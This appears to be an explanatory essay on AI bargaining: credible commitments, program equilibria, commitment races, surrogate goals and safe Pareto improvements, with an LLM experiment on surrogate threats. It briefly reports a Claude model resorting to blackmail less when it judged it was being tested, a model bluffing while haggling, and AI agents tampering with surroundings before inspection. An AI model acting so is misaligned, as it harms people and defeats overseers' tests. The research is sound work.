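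This argument has a gap, because an honest agent can still pass on false information. The owner could tell her agent that she needs at least $40,000 when she would take $20,000, and the agent would repeat this in good faith. If buyers trusted the agent more than they would trust her, she would have a stronger reason to lie to it, and they would soon learn to discount what it said about her limit. The agent would do better to decline to discuss limits and vouch only for things it can check, such as the hours on the machine's meter.

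On present evidence, the case for an agent that never bluffs is stronger. No experiment described here shows that a model earns more by lying about its limits than by staying silent about them, and training models to seek profit made them less honest even though no one asked them to lie. A fair test, with honest and lying agents facing the same opponents, could change this judgement.

A rule against bluffing would not prevent blackmail, however. The model in Anthropic's test may have intended to carry out its threat to expose the affair. Threats from an agent known never to bluff would also be more frightening, since the target could not hope that the agent would back down. Developers who make their agents honest therefore need a separate rule about which threats those agents may make.

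## AI agents that can prove their commitments

An agent that never bluffs would still have to earn a reputation for it over many deals, but software might allow a faster way. The man threatening to burn his neighbour's shed cannot let the neighbour look inside his head to check that he will do it, but one program can read another's instructions before deciding what to do. AI agents that could prove what they are going to do could make promises and threats that nobody would believe from a person.

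### What an agent could show

The most direct evidence would be the agent's own code. Anyone who can read a short, hand-written program can work out what it will do in every situation. A language model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and nobody can yet tell from these how the model would respond to a threat. Cryptography can, however, prove that a particular model produced a particular output. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, reported that this worked for networks the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with a 10- to 20-fold overhead in running time. A buyer could use such a proof to check which model he is bargaining with, but he still would not know what it will do next.

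An AI or its developer could also bind a successor. In June 2026, DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggested training the successor to follow a particular decision theory, or putting norms of impartial bargaining into a specification that outsiders can audit. An auditor would learn how the successor is supposed to bargain, but not whether the training worked. Developers already publish specifications, and Claude Opus 4.7's low honesty score in haggling shows how far a model can depart from one. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* mentions, as a partial remedy, training a delegate for a single negotiation and letting the other side see the details of the training.

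Smart contracts already let people make commitments that others can check. Anyone can read the contract on the blockchain and see how much money it holds, and its owner cannot stop it from paying out once its conditions are met. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that agents could use escrow payments and legal contracts through a suitable interface. However, a smart contract controls only what is on the blockchain. It can take away a man's deposit if a shed burns down, but someone has to report the fire to the blockchain first, and Sun and colleagues warn that people may feed false information to a sound commitment.

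An agent's word alone is much weaker evidence. *Empty Commitments* (2026) uses that phrase for promises an AI agent has no way to keep, such as telling a user that a colleague will call back when the agent cannot make anyone call.

### Cooperation between programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed what readable programs could achieve in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Normally both players defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. In Tennenholtz's version, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program and then makes the move. For example, a player could submit this program: "If the other program's text is the same as mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect."

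1. If both players submit it, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3.
2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, so the other player's program defects.
3. Against a program that defects, the player who switched gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating.
4. Both are less than 3, so neither player gains by switching.

The two programs are therefore a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, which Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. Neither player can get the 5 points for defecting alone, because the other program reacts to the switch before either player moves. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so cooperation is possible but not guaranteed.

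Comparing texts is a fragile method. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs would defect against each other if one were written in C++ and the other in Python. A sturdier program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two programs of this kind will cooperate if they search for a proof for long enough, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. By the theorem, if we can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the statement is provable. If there were a proof that both programs cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so such a proof exists. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since verified a version of this theory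 with proof-checking software.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes another method, a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. If that probability is 5 per cent and two copies meet, the chain of simulations within simulations ends after 20 levels on average. The last simulated program cooperates, and each earlier one copies that move, so both players cooperate. Against this program, a player who always defects averages 1.2 points (5 points 5 per cent of the time and 1 point otherwise), far below the 3 points for cooperating.

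Language models can already take part in such games. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) found that they write programs that analyse an opponent's code and adapt to it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of the opponent's program, to avoid the practical difficulties of exact proof. However, an approximate interpretation can be wrong, and an opponent may write code to mislead the interpreter.

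### A program that punishes unless paid

Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that programs that read each other can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least its threat point, the lowest payoff the other players can force on it. In the game of the shed, the neighbour can hold the man to 0 by refusing to pay. He can push her no lower than −4, because she can always pay. The theorem therefore covers both the outcome in which he leaves her alone, with payoffs of (0, 0), and the one in which she pays him, with payoffs of (4, −4).

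The man's program for the second outcome could be: "Demand $4,000. If her program pays, do nothing. If it refuses, burn the shed." If the neighbour's program pays, the two programs repeat the pair of plans that was already a Nash equilibrium when the man could back down, so extortion is a program equilibrium too. His threat is no longer empty, because his program will carry it out and her program can confirm this by reading his. The peaceful outcome, in which her program would refuse any demand and his never makes one, is also a program equilibrium, and the theorem does not determine which of the two will happen.

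In *Game theory on the blockchain*, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021) build a similar threat with a smart contract. The contract commits one player to an outcome that is disastrous for both unless the other player makes a choice that lowers her own payoff by 1 and raises the first player's by 1. They also point out that the chance to deploy a contract first is never a disadvantage, because a player can always deploy an empty one.

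A contract that can respond to other contracts is even more powerful. The neighbour's best protection so far has been to commit to refusing before the man commits himself. But if he moves first, he can deploy a contract that will burn the shed if she deploys one that forbids her to pay. In *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024), a popsicle vendor charges the buyer the full value of the popsicle by using a contract that depends on the other parties' commitments.

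Careful design can prevent some of these attacks. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) examines contracts for sales in which the buyer puts down a deposit. Under one contract, a seller who commits to withholding the goods can push the buyer into raising a false dispute and losing the deposit. Under another, an outside judge decides disputes. Because the judge sometimes makes mistakes and might penalise the seller, she no longer benefits from provoking a false dispute.

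### Sharing secrets on conditions

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends these ideas to parties with private information. In its main example, two countries are close to war over territory, and the first does not know whether the second is strong or weak. The second could let inspectors in, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences.

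Suppose the territory is worth 10 and a war costs each country 1. The second country has an 80 per cent chance of winning if it is strong and a 40 per cent chance if it is weak, and the first thinks both equally likely. A war is then worth 7 to a strong second country and 3 to a weak one. As in Fearon's example, the first country does better on average by offering 3 and risking a war. A weak second country accepts, which leaves the first country 7, and a strong one refuses and fights a war worth 1 to the first country.

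A strong country could avoid the war by admitting inspectors, but the first country would then offer it only 7, which is what it expects from fighting. If an attack on the weak point would reduce the strong country's payoff by another 3, it does better to keep the inspectors out and fight.

Now suppose each country can bind itself to a program that reads the other's. The second country's program reveals everything, but only to a program that will never attack the weak point and will offer 8 if the second country is strong. If the second country is strong, it now gets 8 instead of 7. The first country gets 2 instead of 1 against a strong opponent and still gets 7 against a weak one. If either country submits a different program, the other reveals nothing and fights.

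DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that programs like these can achieve any efficient outcome in equilibrium, as long as each party expects to do at least as well as it would if the others punished it. The result rests on several assumptions:

- a party can withhold its information but cannot fake it;
- each party can bind itself to a program that responds to the others' programs, and they submit these programs at the same time;
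- the parties agree on how likely each piece of private information was at the outset;
- they can all observe the same random signal, in case they need to settle something by chance.

The first two assumptions explain how the result avoids Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit on bargaining. The buyer who values a car at 0.8 and the seller who values it at 0.6 failed to trade because the buyer had a reason to offer less than 0.8 and the seller had a reason to ask for more than 0.6. If their programs could verify each other's values, and each revealed its own value only to a program bound to trade at the midpoint, the car would sell for 0.7.

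An efficient outcome may still be unjust. Economists would also call the outcome efficient when the neighbour pays $4,000 to save her shed, because nothing is wasted. There are also many efficient outcomes, and the theorem does not cover how the parties settle on one.

In practice, an agent that shares its code may give away the secrets stored in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the agents in a secure box, where they can read each other in full but can report back only what both have agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. They say that no current AI system or human institution has the transparency and ability to commit that their result requires.

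### The race to commit first

These results assume that the players submit their programs at the same time, but real agents can choose when to commit. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who care only about consequences will want to commit as early as possible. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away her steering wheel wins, because the other driver can then only swerve or crash.

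Whether an agent goes first depends more on what each agent knows than on when it acts. An agent that has learned of the other's commitment has a reason to give way to it, so each gains by committing before it has learned much. Kokotajlo points out that the agents would do better as a group if they all thought first. But each agent is under pressure to make a permanent decision when it understands the situation least.

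The danger is greatest when commitments take time to become visible. Suppose each of two agents will bind itself at a random moment in the next hour, unless it has already verified the other's commitment. If verification takes six minutes, the second agent has a 19 per cent chance of binding itself without knowing about the first agent's commitment. If verification takes one minute, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. But faster verification also gives each agent more reason to go first. If both plan to bind themselves at random moments within the first ten minutes, the risk is back to 19 per cent, even with one-minute verification.

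Agents that only want to protect themselves can also end up in conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One counts any demand for more than Nash's rule allows as bullying. The other uses a rule proposed by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose they are dividing 10 units of computing power, of which the first system can use at most 5 and the second can use all 10. Nash's rule gives each of them 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each two thirds of its maximum, which is about 3.3 for the first and 6.7 for the second. The first system insists on 5 and the second on 6.7, so they fight because each considers the other's demand bullying.

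One objection is that advanced AI systems would see this coming. Kokotajlo replies that they may have to commit before they are wise enough to see it. Another objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that people cannot easily bind themselves, and recalls a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. An AI system might be able to make such a threat binding by altering its own code. He describes his claims as weakly held, and the argument remains theoretical.

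*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence, originally argued that an agent could resist such pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The post now claims only that its method could stop a small clash between commitments from turning into a disaster.

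### A model that does not assume equilibrium

DiGiovanni's 2026 model divides bargaining into two phases. The second begins when each agent knows which single program the other has committed to. The programs then exchange demands and state what they will do if the talks fail. If the demands are compatible, the agents share the resource. If they are incompatible, such as 50 per cent and 70 per cent, both agents do what their programs stated, which may mean walking away or fighting.

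In the first phase, before the programs are fixed, an agent can do three things:

- commit itself to some limits on the program it will use;
- open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments;
- prepare, for example by thinking or by developing better ways to commit.

A partial commitment lets an agent rule out some options early and choose among the rest once it knows more. For example, it might commit to never accepting less than half but decide later how much to demand.

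An agent can avoid being rushed by closing a communication channel. Suppose one agent, Alice, wants to use a sophisticated program but cannot yet prove that she will. Her opponent, Bob, could commit to a high demand in the meantime, but this would help him only if she found out and gave way. By closing the channel until she is ready, she shows him that he cannot influence her. Schelling described the same advantage in being out of reach. The risk is also the same, because Bob may have closed his channel too.

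The model does not make the usual assumption that the agents end up in a Nash equilibrium. That assumption is reasonable when the parties have correct expectations about each other. Here, the agents make irreversible commitments before they know what the other has committed to, and DiGiovanni does not assume that their guesses are accurate. Alice may demand 60 per cent because she wrongly expects Bob to settle for 40, and by the time she finds out, neither can back down. DiGiovanni considers dropping the equilibrium assumption one of the most important starting points for a theory of AI bargaining.

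The model makes strong assumptions. Every commitment is fully credible, there is no private information, and only two agents bargain at a time, so neither has a reputation to protect. It also has no numbers, so for now it helps organise the problem but cannot show how often bargaining would fail.

### Fewer bluffs, more threats

*Math for AI safety* (2026) presents the hopeful view that programs can be transparent to one another in a way that people cannot, and can therefore cooperate where classical game theory predicts they will defect. Full transparency may not be necessary. Duclaux and colleagues ran computer experiments in which programs had only partial information about each other. They found that greater transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium, and that it also increased cooperation when successful programs became more common over time.

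These experiments used the prisoner's dilemma, which is a favourable case because the punishment is to defect. Defecting does the punisher no harm and leaves the other player no worse off than if neither could read the other's program. In the game of the shed, the punishment hurts both sides and leaves the neighbour far worse off than by default, and the same technology makes that punishment believable too.

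Transparency would end bluffing, but that may not help the victims. In the earlier example of 20 committed men and 80 bluffers, the neighbours refused everyone and lost $200,000. If they could check who was committed, they would pay only the 20, at a total cost of $80,000. But the other 80 would then have a reason to commit too. If they all did, the neighbours would pay $400,000, twice what they lost when they could not tell a bluff from a real threat. No sheds would burn, so transparency would look like a success to anyone who counted only conflicts.

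The neighbours could prove that they will never pay, but they would have to do so before the men committed themselves, so the two sides would again be racing to commit first.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) therefore calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". It gives the example of ransomware, which would become more effective if attackers could prove that they would restore the victim's data after payment. Doubt that they will do so is one of the few things that now discourage victims from paying.

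The same report warns about commitments that go wrong. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if its leaders were incapacitated. A false alarm in such a system could be catastrophic, but letting a person overrule the system would make the threat less credible. Even when people can intervene, they may fail to do so. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft, killing both people on board. The system's operators had a minute to override it, but they trusted it.

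The report favours building trust in ways that help cooperation more than coercion. For example, if every agent had a unique identifier, others could check its record. An agent could also build a reputation for carrying out threats, but it would have to accept the losses from doing so and escape punishment.

### Whether anyone can check

All of this matters less if nobody can verify what an AI system will do. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* doubts that greater intelligence will be enough for this. People have about 86 billion neurons but still cannot explain most of what the 302-neuron nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans* does. AI systems trained separately by different developers may understand each other less well than people understand each other, because people share an evolutionary history. An agent could also tamper with its surroundings before an inspection,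 for instance by setting up another system to break the agreement on its behalf.

A reader of that essay suggested that an agent that cannot interpret another's weights could still run a copy of it in invented situations, such as a chance to betray its partner, and see what it does. This works only if the copy cannot tell that it is being tested. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail far less often when it wrote that its situation was probably a test than when it wrote that the situation seemed real. Another reader was more hopeful and thought that an advanced AI might find it easier to scrutinise a neural network than to hide its own intentions in one.

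A much more capable system could act as a referee and check everyone's commitments, but running it might cost more than the agreements were worth.

The essay also argues that these difficulties may hinder threats more than cooperation. If verifying a commitment takes work from both sides, two trading partners have a reason to do that work, while the target of a threat can refuse. The exception is a simple automatic device, such as a sensor wired to a weapon, which the target may understand at a glance. Such devices suit destructive threats better than complicated agreements. Escrow can already secure a simple trade. But if agents can still verify only simple devices, credible threats may become possible well before the detailed promises that conditional disclosure needs.

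## Redirecting threats with surrogate goals

If AI agents can make believable threats before they can make detailed promises, some threateners who cannot back down will meet targets who refuse, and the threats will be carried out. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a principal gives an agent, meant to redirect threats, and the harm from carrying them out, toward something the principal does not care about.

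Baumann's 2017 essay *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* illustrates the idea with Alice, who fears that someone will threaten to kill her unless she hands over money. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice might still pay, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, the only result is a platinum sphere. People can hardly change their goals this way, but developers might be able to build such a goal into an AI agent.

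### The shed with a surrogate goal

Suppose the neighbour lets an AI agent deal with the man's demand for $4,000, and the agent refuses half the time. The man has bound himself to carry out his threat, and burning the shed would cost him $1,000. The neighbour gives her agent the surrogate goal of treating a threat by the man to burn $1,000 of his own money exactly as seriously as a threat to burn her shed. The table shows the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with the man's first.

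| | He threatens the shed | He threatens his own money |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays | (4, −4) | (4, −4) |
| The agent refuses | (−1, −10) | (−1, 0) |
| Average | (1.5, −7) | (1.5, −2) |

The man expects $1,500 either way. The neighbour's expected loss falls from $7,000 to $2,000, because a refusal no longer costs her anything. She gains from the change unless her agent always pays, in which case it makes no difference.

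However, once the man has threatened only his own money, she would like the agent to refuse. If it paid just one time in five when he threatened the money, that threat would be worth nothing to him, and he would go back to threatening the shed. The agent therefore has to keep paying to prevent something its principal knows is harmless.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, no matter how they would have bargained without it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced safe Pareto improvements with a story about two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country leaves the decision to a commission, which can demand the desert or hold back. If both commissions send armies to demand it, the countries go to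 war and each gets −3. If only one demands it, its country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

The countries can instead tell their commissions to leave the armies at home but treat a clash between unarmed demands as if it were worth −3 to each side. The commissions then face the same choice as before, so Oesterheld and Conitzer assume they will play it the same way. Without armies, a clash is actually worth 1 to each country. In one equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so the demands clash one time in sixteen, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know these odds to see that the change can't hurt them.

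Each country must make its instructions depend on the other's. Otherwise, a country could send its army against an unarmed rival and get a payoff of 5, leaving the rival with −5.

Simulated conflict is another example. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (published by the research group Center on Long-Term Risk in April 2026) describes agents that bargain as they otherwise would but, if talks fail, settle the dispute with a simulated war. In the earlier dispute over a province worth 10, a real war was worth 4 to each state. A simulated war with the same even odds would be worth 5 to each, and nobody would die. Single combat between champions is a rough historical precedent.

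A vow never to yield would protect the neighbour completely if it deterred the man, but she loses $10,000 if it fails. Since the surrogate goal limits her average loss to $2,000, the vow is better only if it prevents more than 80 per cent of the threats. The vow also denies threateners money, and Baumann points out that they may punish such vows to discourage them. A surrogate goal gives them no reason to do so, since it leaves their prospects unchanged.

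The neighbour could also pay the man a fixed sum to stay away instead of adopting a surrogate goal. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, note that she would then have to estimate how much he could otherwise have extracted. She doesn't need this estimate with a surrogate goal.

### Giving the threatener a reason to switch

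The man will threaten his own money only if he believes that the agent cares about it. The agent might fool him by pretending to care, but if he sees through the pretence, he will threaten the shed. Even a real surrogate goal is hard to advertise, because an agent that has acquired one has a reason to hide it to avoid threats against it. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change beforehand or building the goal in from the start. If the man still doesn't believe the agent has the goal, he threatens the shed as he would have anyway, so the neighbour is no worse off.

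The agent might also want to remove the surrogate goal later, or protect it with a second surrogate goal. To prevent this, its designers would have to make it keep its new goals.

Even a man who believes all this has no reason to switch, since both threats are worth $1,500 to him. DiGiovanni proposes making the surrogate threat slightly cheaper to carry out. For example, the agent could respond to a threat to burn $990 as it would to a threat against the shed that would cost the man $1,000. He would then save $10 whenever he had to carry out the threat. The neighbour could offer a larger discount if the man doubted that the agent would respond as promised.

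The right discount is harder to set when she doesn't know his costs. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a threatener who alone knows how much each threat would cost him, for example in damage to his reputation. Suppose that burning the shed would cost some men $500 and others $1,500, and the surrogate threat is to burn $1,000. The first group would still threaten to burn the shed. The second group would switch, but threats would now be worth $250 more to them on average, so some who would have left her alone might now threaten her. If she lowered the surrogate threat to just under $500, both groups would switch, but the second group would gain about $500 on average.

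A threatener might also combine the two threats to put maximum pressure on the agent. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal without an upper limit, such as preventing larger and larger spheres, so that a threatener can escalate by threatening a bigger sphere instead. The goal should also be unlikely to matter in ordinary life, or the agent might waste its principal's resources preventing harmless events that nobody had threatened to cause.

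A surrogate goal may also fail to redirect a threat when other people share the original goal. If Alice's relatives also want her to live but have each chosen a different surrogate goal, a death threat pressures the whole family, while a threat to make Alice's sphere pressures only her. An extortionist might therefore prefer the death threat, unless the family could agree on related surrogate goals.

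### Cheaper conflict can make both sides worse off

People who expect conflict to harm them less may demand more. When the two partners dividing 10 can each commit to taking at least 6, each ends up with −7 if both commit and carry out their threats. In the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each commits about 8 per cent of the time and gets 4.92 on average.

Suppose they agree that a collision will leave each with 0 instead of −7. If they kept committing at the same rate, their average payoff would rise to about 4.97. But committing is now safer, so they move to the earlier equilibrium for a collision worth 0, where each commits 20 per cent of the time and gets only 4.8. The agreement was supposed to be safe, but it leaves both partners worse off because it leads them to commit more often.

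DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that would rule this out:

- Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if the other side had not joined the agreement.
- Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands as if it had known, before choosing them, that the other side would not join.

An agent can satisfy participation independence without satisfying foreknowledge independence. Suppose it expects the other side to join and therefore demands 60 per cent instead of 50. If it still demands 60 per cent when the other side stays out, it satisfies participation independence. But it would have demanded only 50 if it had known this in advance, so it violates foreknowledge independence. Researchers disagree about whether this second, stricter condition is necessary. It seems important for agents that deal with many counterparts, because higher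 demands chosen in the hope of a harmless conflict could cause a real one with somebody who refuses to join.

Another way to keep demands unchanged is to give away what the parties save by avoiding conflict. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a game of chicken in which two drivers get 3 each if both swerve and −9 each if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The drivers can play on paper first and agree that if both write "dare", they will both swerve in reality. That would save them a total of 24, but if they kept that gain, writing "dare" would no longer be dangerous.

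They therefore sell the saving to an outside bettor in advance. If both write "dare", they swerve and pay the bettor 12 each, which leaves each with −9, as in a real crash. They share the bettor's payment whatever happens, so it gives neither a reason to play differently. In the equilibrium where each dares one time in six, the bettor can expect to receive two thirds on average. If the bettor pays that amount for the bet, the drivers' combined average payoff rises from 5.33 to 6. The bettor must have no influence over the drivers. The drivers must also not commit to daring before the sale, because they could use that to push up the price.

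### Agreeing on an improvement

The parties may also prefer different improvements. If negotiations break down, one state might want to settle the dispute by simulating a war, which it would probably win, while the other would rather toss a coin. They would then have to bargain over how to avoid the harm from failed bargaining.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, offer a partial solution for programs that can read each other. Each player submits a program with an ordinary bargaining strategy as its default and a procedure for renegotiating a bad outcome. The simplest version works as follows:

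1. If the other program cannot renegotiate, play the default strategy.
2. If it can, work out what would happen if both programs played their defaults.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, carry it out.
4. Otherwise, accept the default outcome.

The players submit their programs at the same time, so neither can base its default demand on the other's program. This satisfies participation independence. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that a player never expects to lose by adding such a procedure if it is certain that nobody will punish it for doing so.

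A more advanced program deals with disagreement about the improvement by proposing a set of acceptable outcomes. In the paper's example, two assistants try to arrange a meeting for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, the second slot is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants disagree, there is no meeting and both principals get 0.

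The first assistant can safely offer to fall back on the third slot. The second principal would get 1 from it, the same as from accepting the first slot, so the offer does not reward holding out. The second assistant can make the same offer for the same reason, so the principals meet and get 1 each.

More generally, under similar assumptions about punishment, each player is willing to use a program that leaves everyone at least as well off as in their least favourite efficient outcome. In a dispute like this one, that means nobody does worse than if they had given in completely. In the case of the shed, this guarantee would limit the damage but would not protect the neighbour from the demand. If her program refused to pay, the two programs could agree that she would destroy $4,000 of her own money and the man would leave the shed alone. She would lose as much as if she had paid, and he would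 get nothing, but both would be better off than after a fire.

DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda treats three assumptions behind these results as unsettled. One is that the players commit at the same time. An agent that moves first may be able to influence what the other does. Unpublished work suggests that the core argument still holds in that case, but DiGiovanni says this needs more precise checking.

The assumption that nobody will punish an agent for offering a fallback is also in doubt. An agent could make the offer only to opponents who don't bargain harder because of it. But an opponent might respond to a crude fact, such as whether the agent uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and demand more from every agent that does. The program published in 2024 also makes its offer too freely, so an opponent has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. DiGiovanni thinks this would be easy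 to fix but has not confirmed it.

The results also require each agent to verify how the other's program would have responded to a different program, which is hard with a language model. Surrogate goals might avoid the problem if the other side needs to verify only that the agent has the new goal.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared several kinds of safe Pareto improvement on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Improvements were larger and possible much more often when the players could pay each other. But payments tended to make it harder to agree on one improvement, because the players could then bargain over how to divide the gain.

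### An experiment with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models could follow a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they checked and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its online directory. In the ordinary version, it threatens to spend money on spreading damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A third version contains a pointless threat, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas.

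In early trials, some models tended to refuse every threat, which would have made it trivial to treat the two kinds of threat alike. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. The researchers therefore wrote longer instructions to make the models' ordinary responses more varied and to discourage yielding to pointless threats. The results show how well the models copied this adjusted behaviour, which may differ from how they would respond without the instructions.

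They then compared three main methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to respond to surrogate threats as it did to ordinary ones.
- A three-step procedure asked the model to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into an ordinary one and respond to the translation, with each step in a separate conversation.

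The separate conversations matter because a model that knows a threat is harmless might be less willing to give in. In the last step of the procedure, the model sees only the ordinary threat.

The researchers sampled 20 responses to each scenario to estimate how often a model gave in. Fine-tuning reproduced the ordinary behaviour best, with the three-step procedure close behind, while the simple prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged and generally didn't make models more likely to give in to pointless ones.

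Another 1,216 scenarios tested whether the models would try to prevent money from burning when nobody had made a threat. An agent with a badly implemented goal might, for instance, campaign against an art installation that burned banknotes. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the models could reason in writing first and by more than 10 when they couldn't. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points. In standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, the simple prompt substantially lowered some scores, including those of Claude 3 Opus, which seems to have refused more questions. The other two methods had little or no effect on scores.

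The three-step procedure therefore performed best overall, though GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the researchers had usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. They fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, so it is unclear how well fine-tuning would work on other models. All the models were from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be better at following the instructions or more reluctant to pay to prevent something harmless.

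The experiment also tested only how the target responds, so it did not show whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it. The models could only give in or refuse, and every surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart. A real restaurant owner could answer the rumours with advertisements, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

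### Commitments that rule out these solutions

An agent can lose the chance to use a safe Pareto improvement by committing itself too early. If the man has already wired an automatic fire-starter to the shed, he cannot switch to burning his own money when he learns about the surrogate goal. Developers could make a similar mistake by forbidding an AI system to change its goals without human approval. In DiGiovanni's example, a war between AI systems has killed everyone who could approve a surrogate goal. The developers could have let the system adopt a surrogate goal without approval when it could not consult a human.

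An agent's demands may also depend on whether it sets them before or after the surrogate goal is in place. If it already has the surrogate goal, it has a reason to moderate its demands to avoid threats against that goal. If it sets its demands first, knowing that a successor will have the surrogate goal, it has less reason for restraint because it does not care about the threats that will follow.

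DiGiovanni's agenda includes plans to test whether current models make such mistakes. The tests would check whether models endorse irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, including when a user asks for the commitment. They would also check whether models suggest safe Pareto improvements when these would clearly help, understand them once explained, and look for relevant information before making a high-stakes decision. The tests would start with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between agents and simulations such as Project Kahn's nuclear crises.

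The agenda mentions a preliminary example but gives no failure rates. It also reports, from informal experience, that current models mostly reason poorly about these ideas even with plenty of background material. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists a later guide to running the tests, which discusses what should count as an unambiguous failure. This is hard to define because an agent may have a good reason to reject a particular improvement.

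### Surrogate goals and a norm against threats

A surrogate goal lets the man keep collecting money, so adopting one may seem like accepting extortion. Baumann agrees that it would be better to prevent threats altogether and proposes surrogate goals for threats that other measures fail to prevent. Surrogate goals are compatible in principle with a norm against threats, because the norm restrains the person who might make a threat and the surrogate goal protects the target when the norm fails.

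Surrogate goals and norms against threats can conflict if the norm covers only threats of harmful acts. Suppose that anyone who threatens to burn a shed faces an expected penalty of $3,000. The threat is worth only $1,500 to the man before the penalty, so he leaves his neighbour alone. But if he can lawfully threaten to burn his own money, her surrogate goal gives him a threat he can use without penalty. He makes it, and she loses $2,000 on average when she would otherwise have lost nothing.

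The penalty therefore has to cover surrogate threats too, but it could be slightly lower for them, say $2,500. Neither kind of threat would then be profitable, but someone who made one anyway because they overestimated how often the agent would pay would have a reason to choose the harmless surrogate threat.

The law could build on the rules against blackmail, which already punish some demands backed by lawful acts. The counterfactual test would also work unusually well here, since hardly anyone would burn $1,000 except to put pressure on somebody. But a court might doubt that burning one's own money is a menace to a neighbour who doesn't care about it, especially if she deliberately built an agent that cares.
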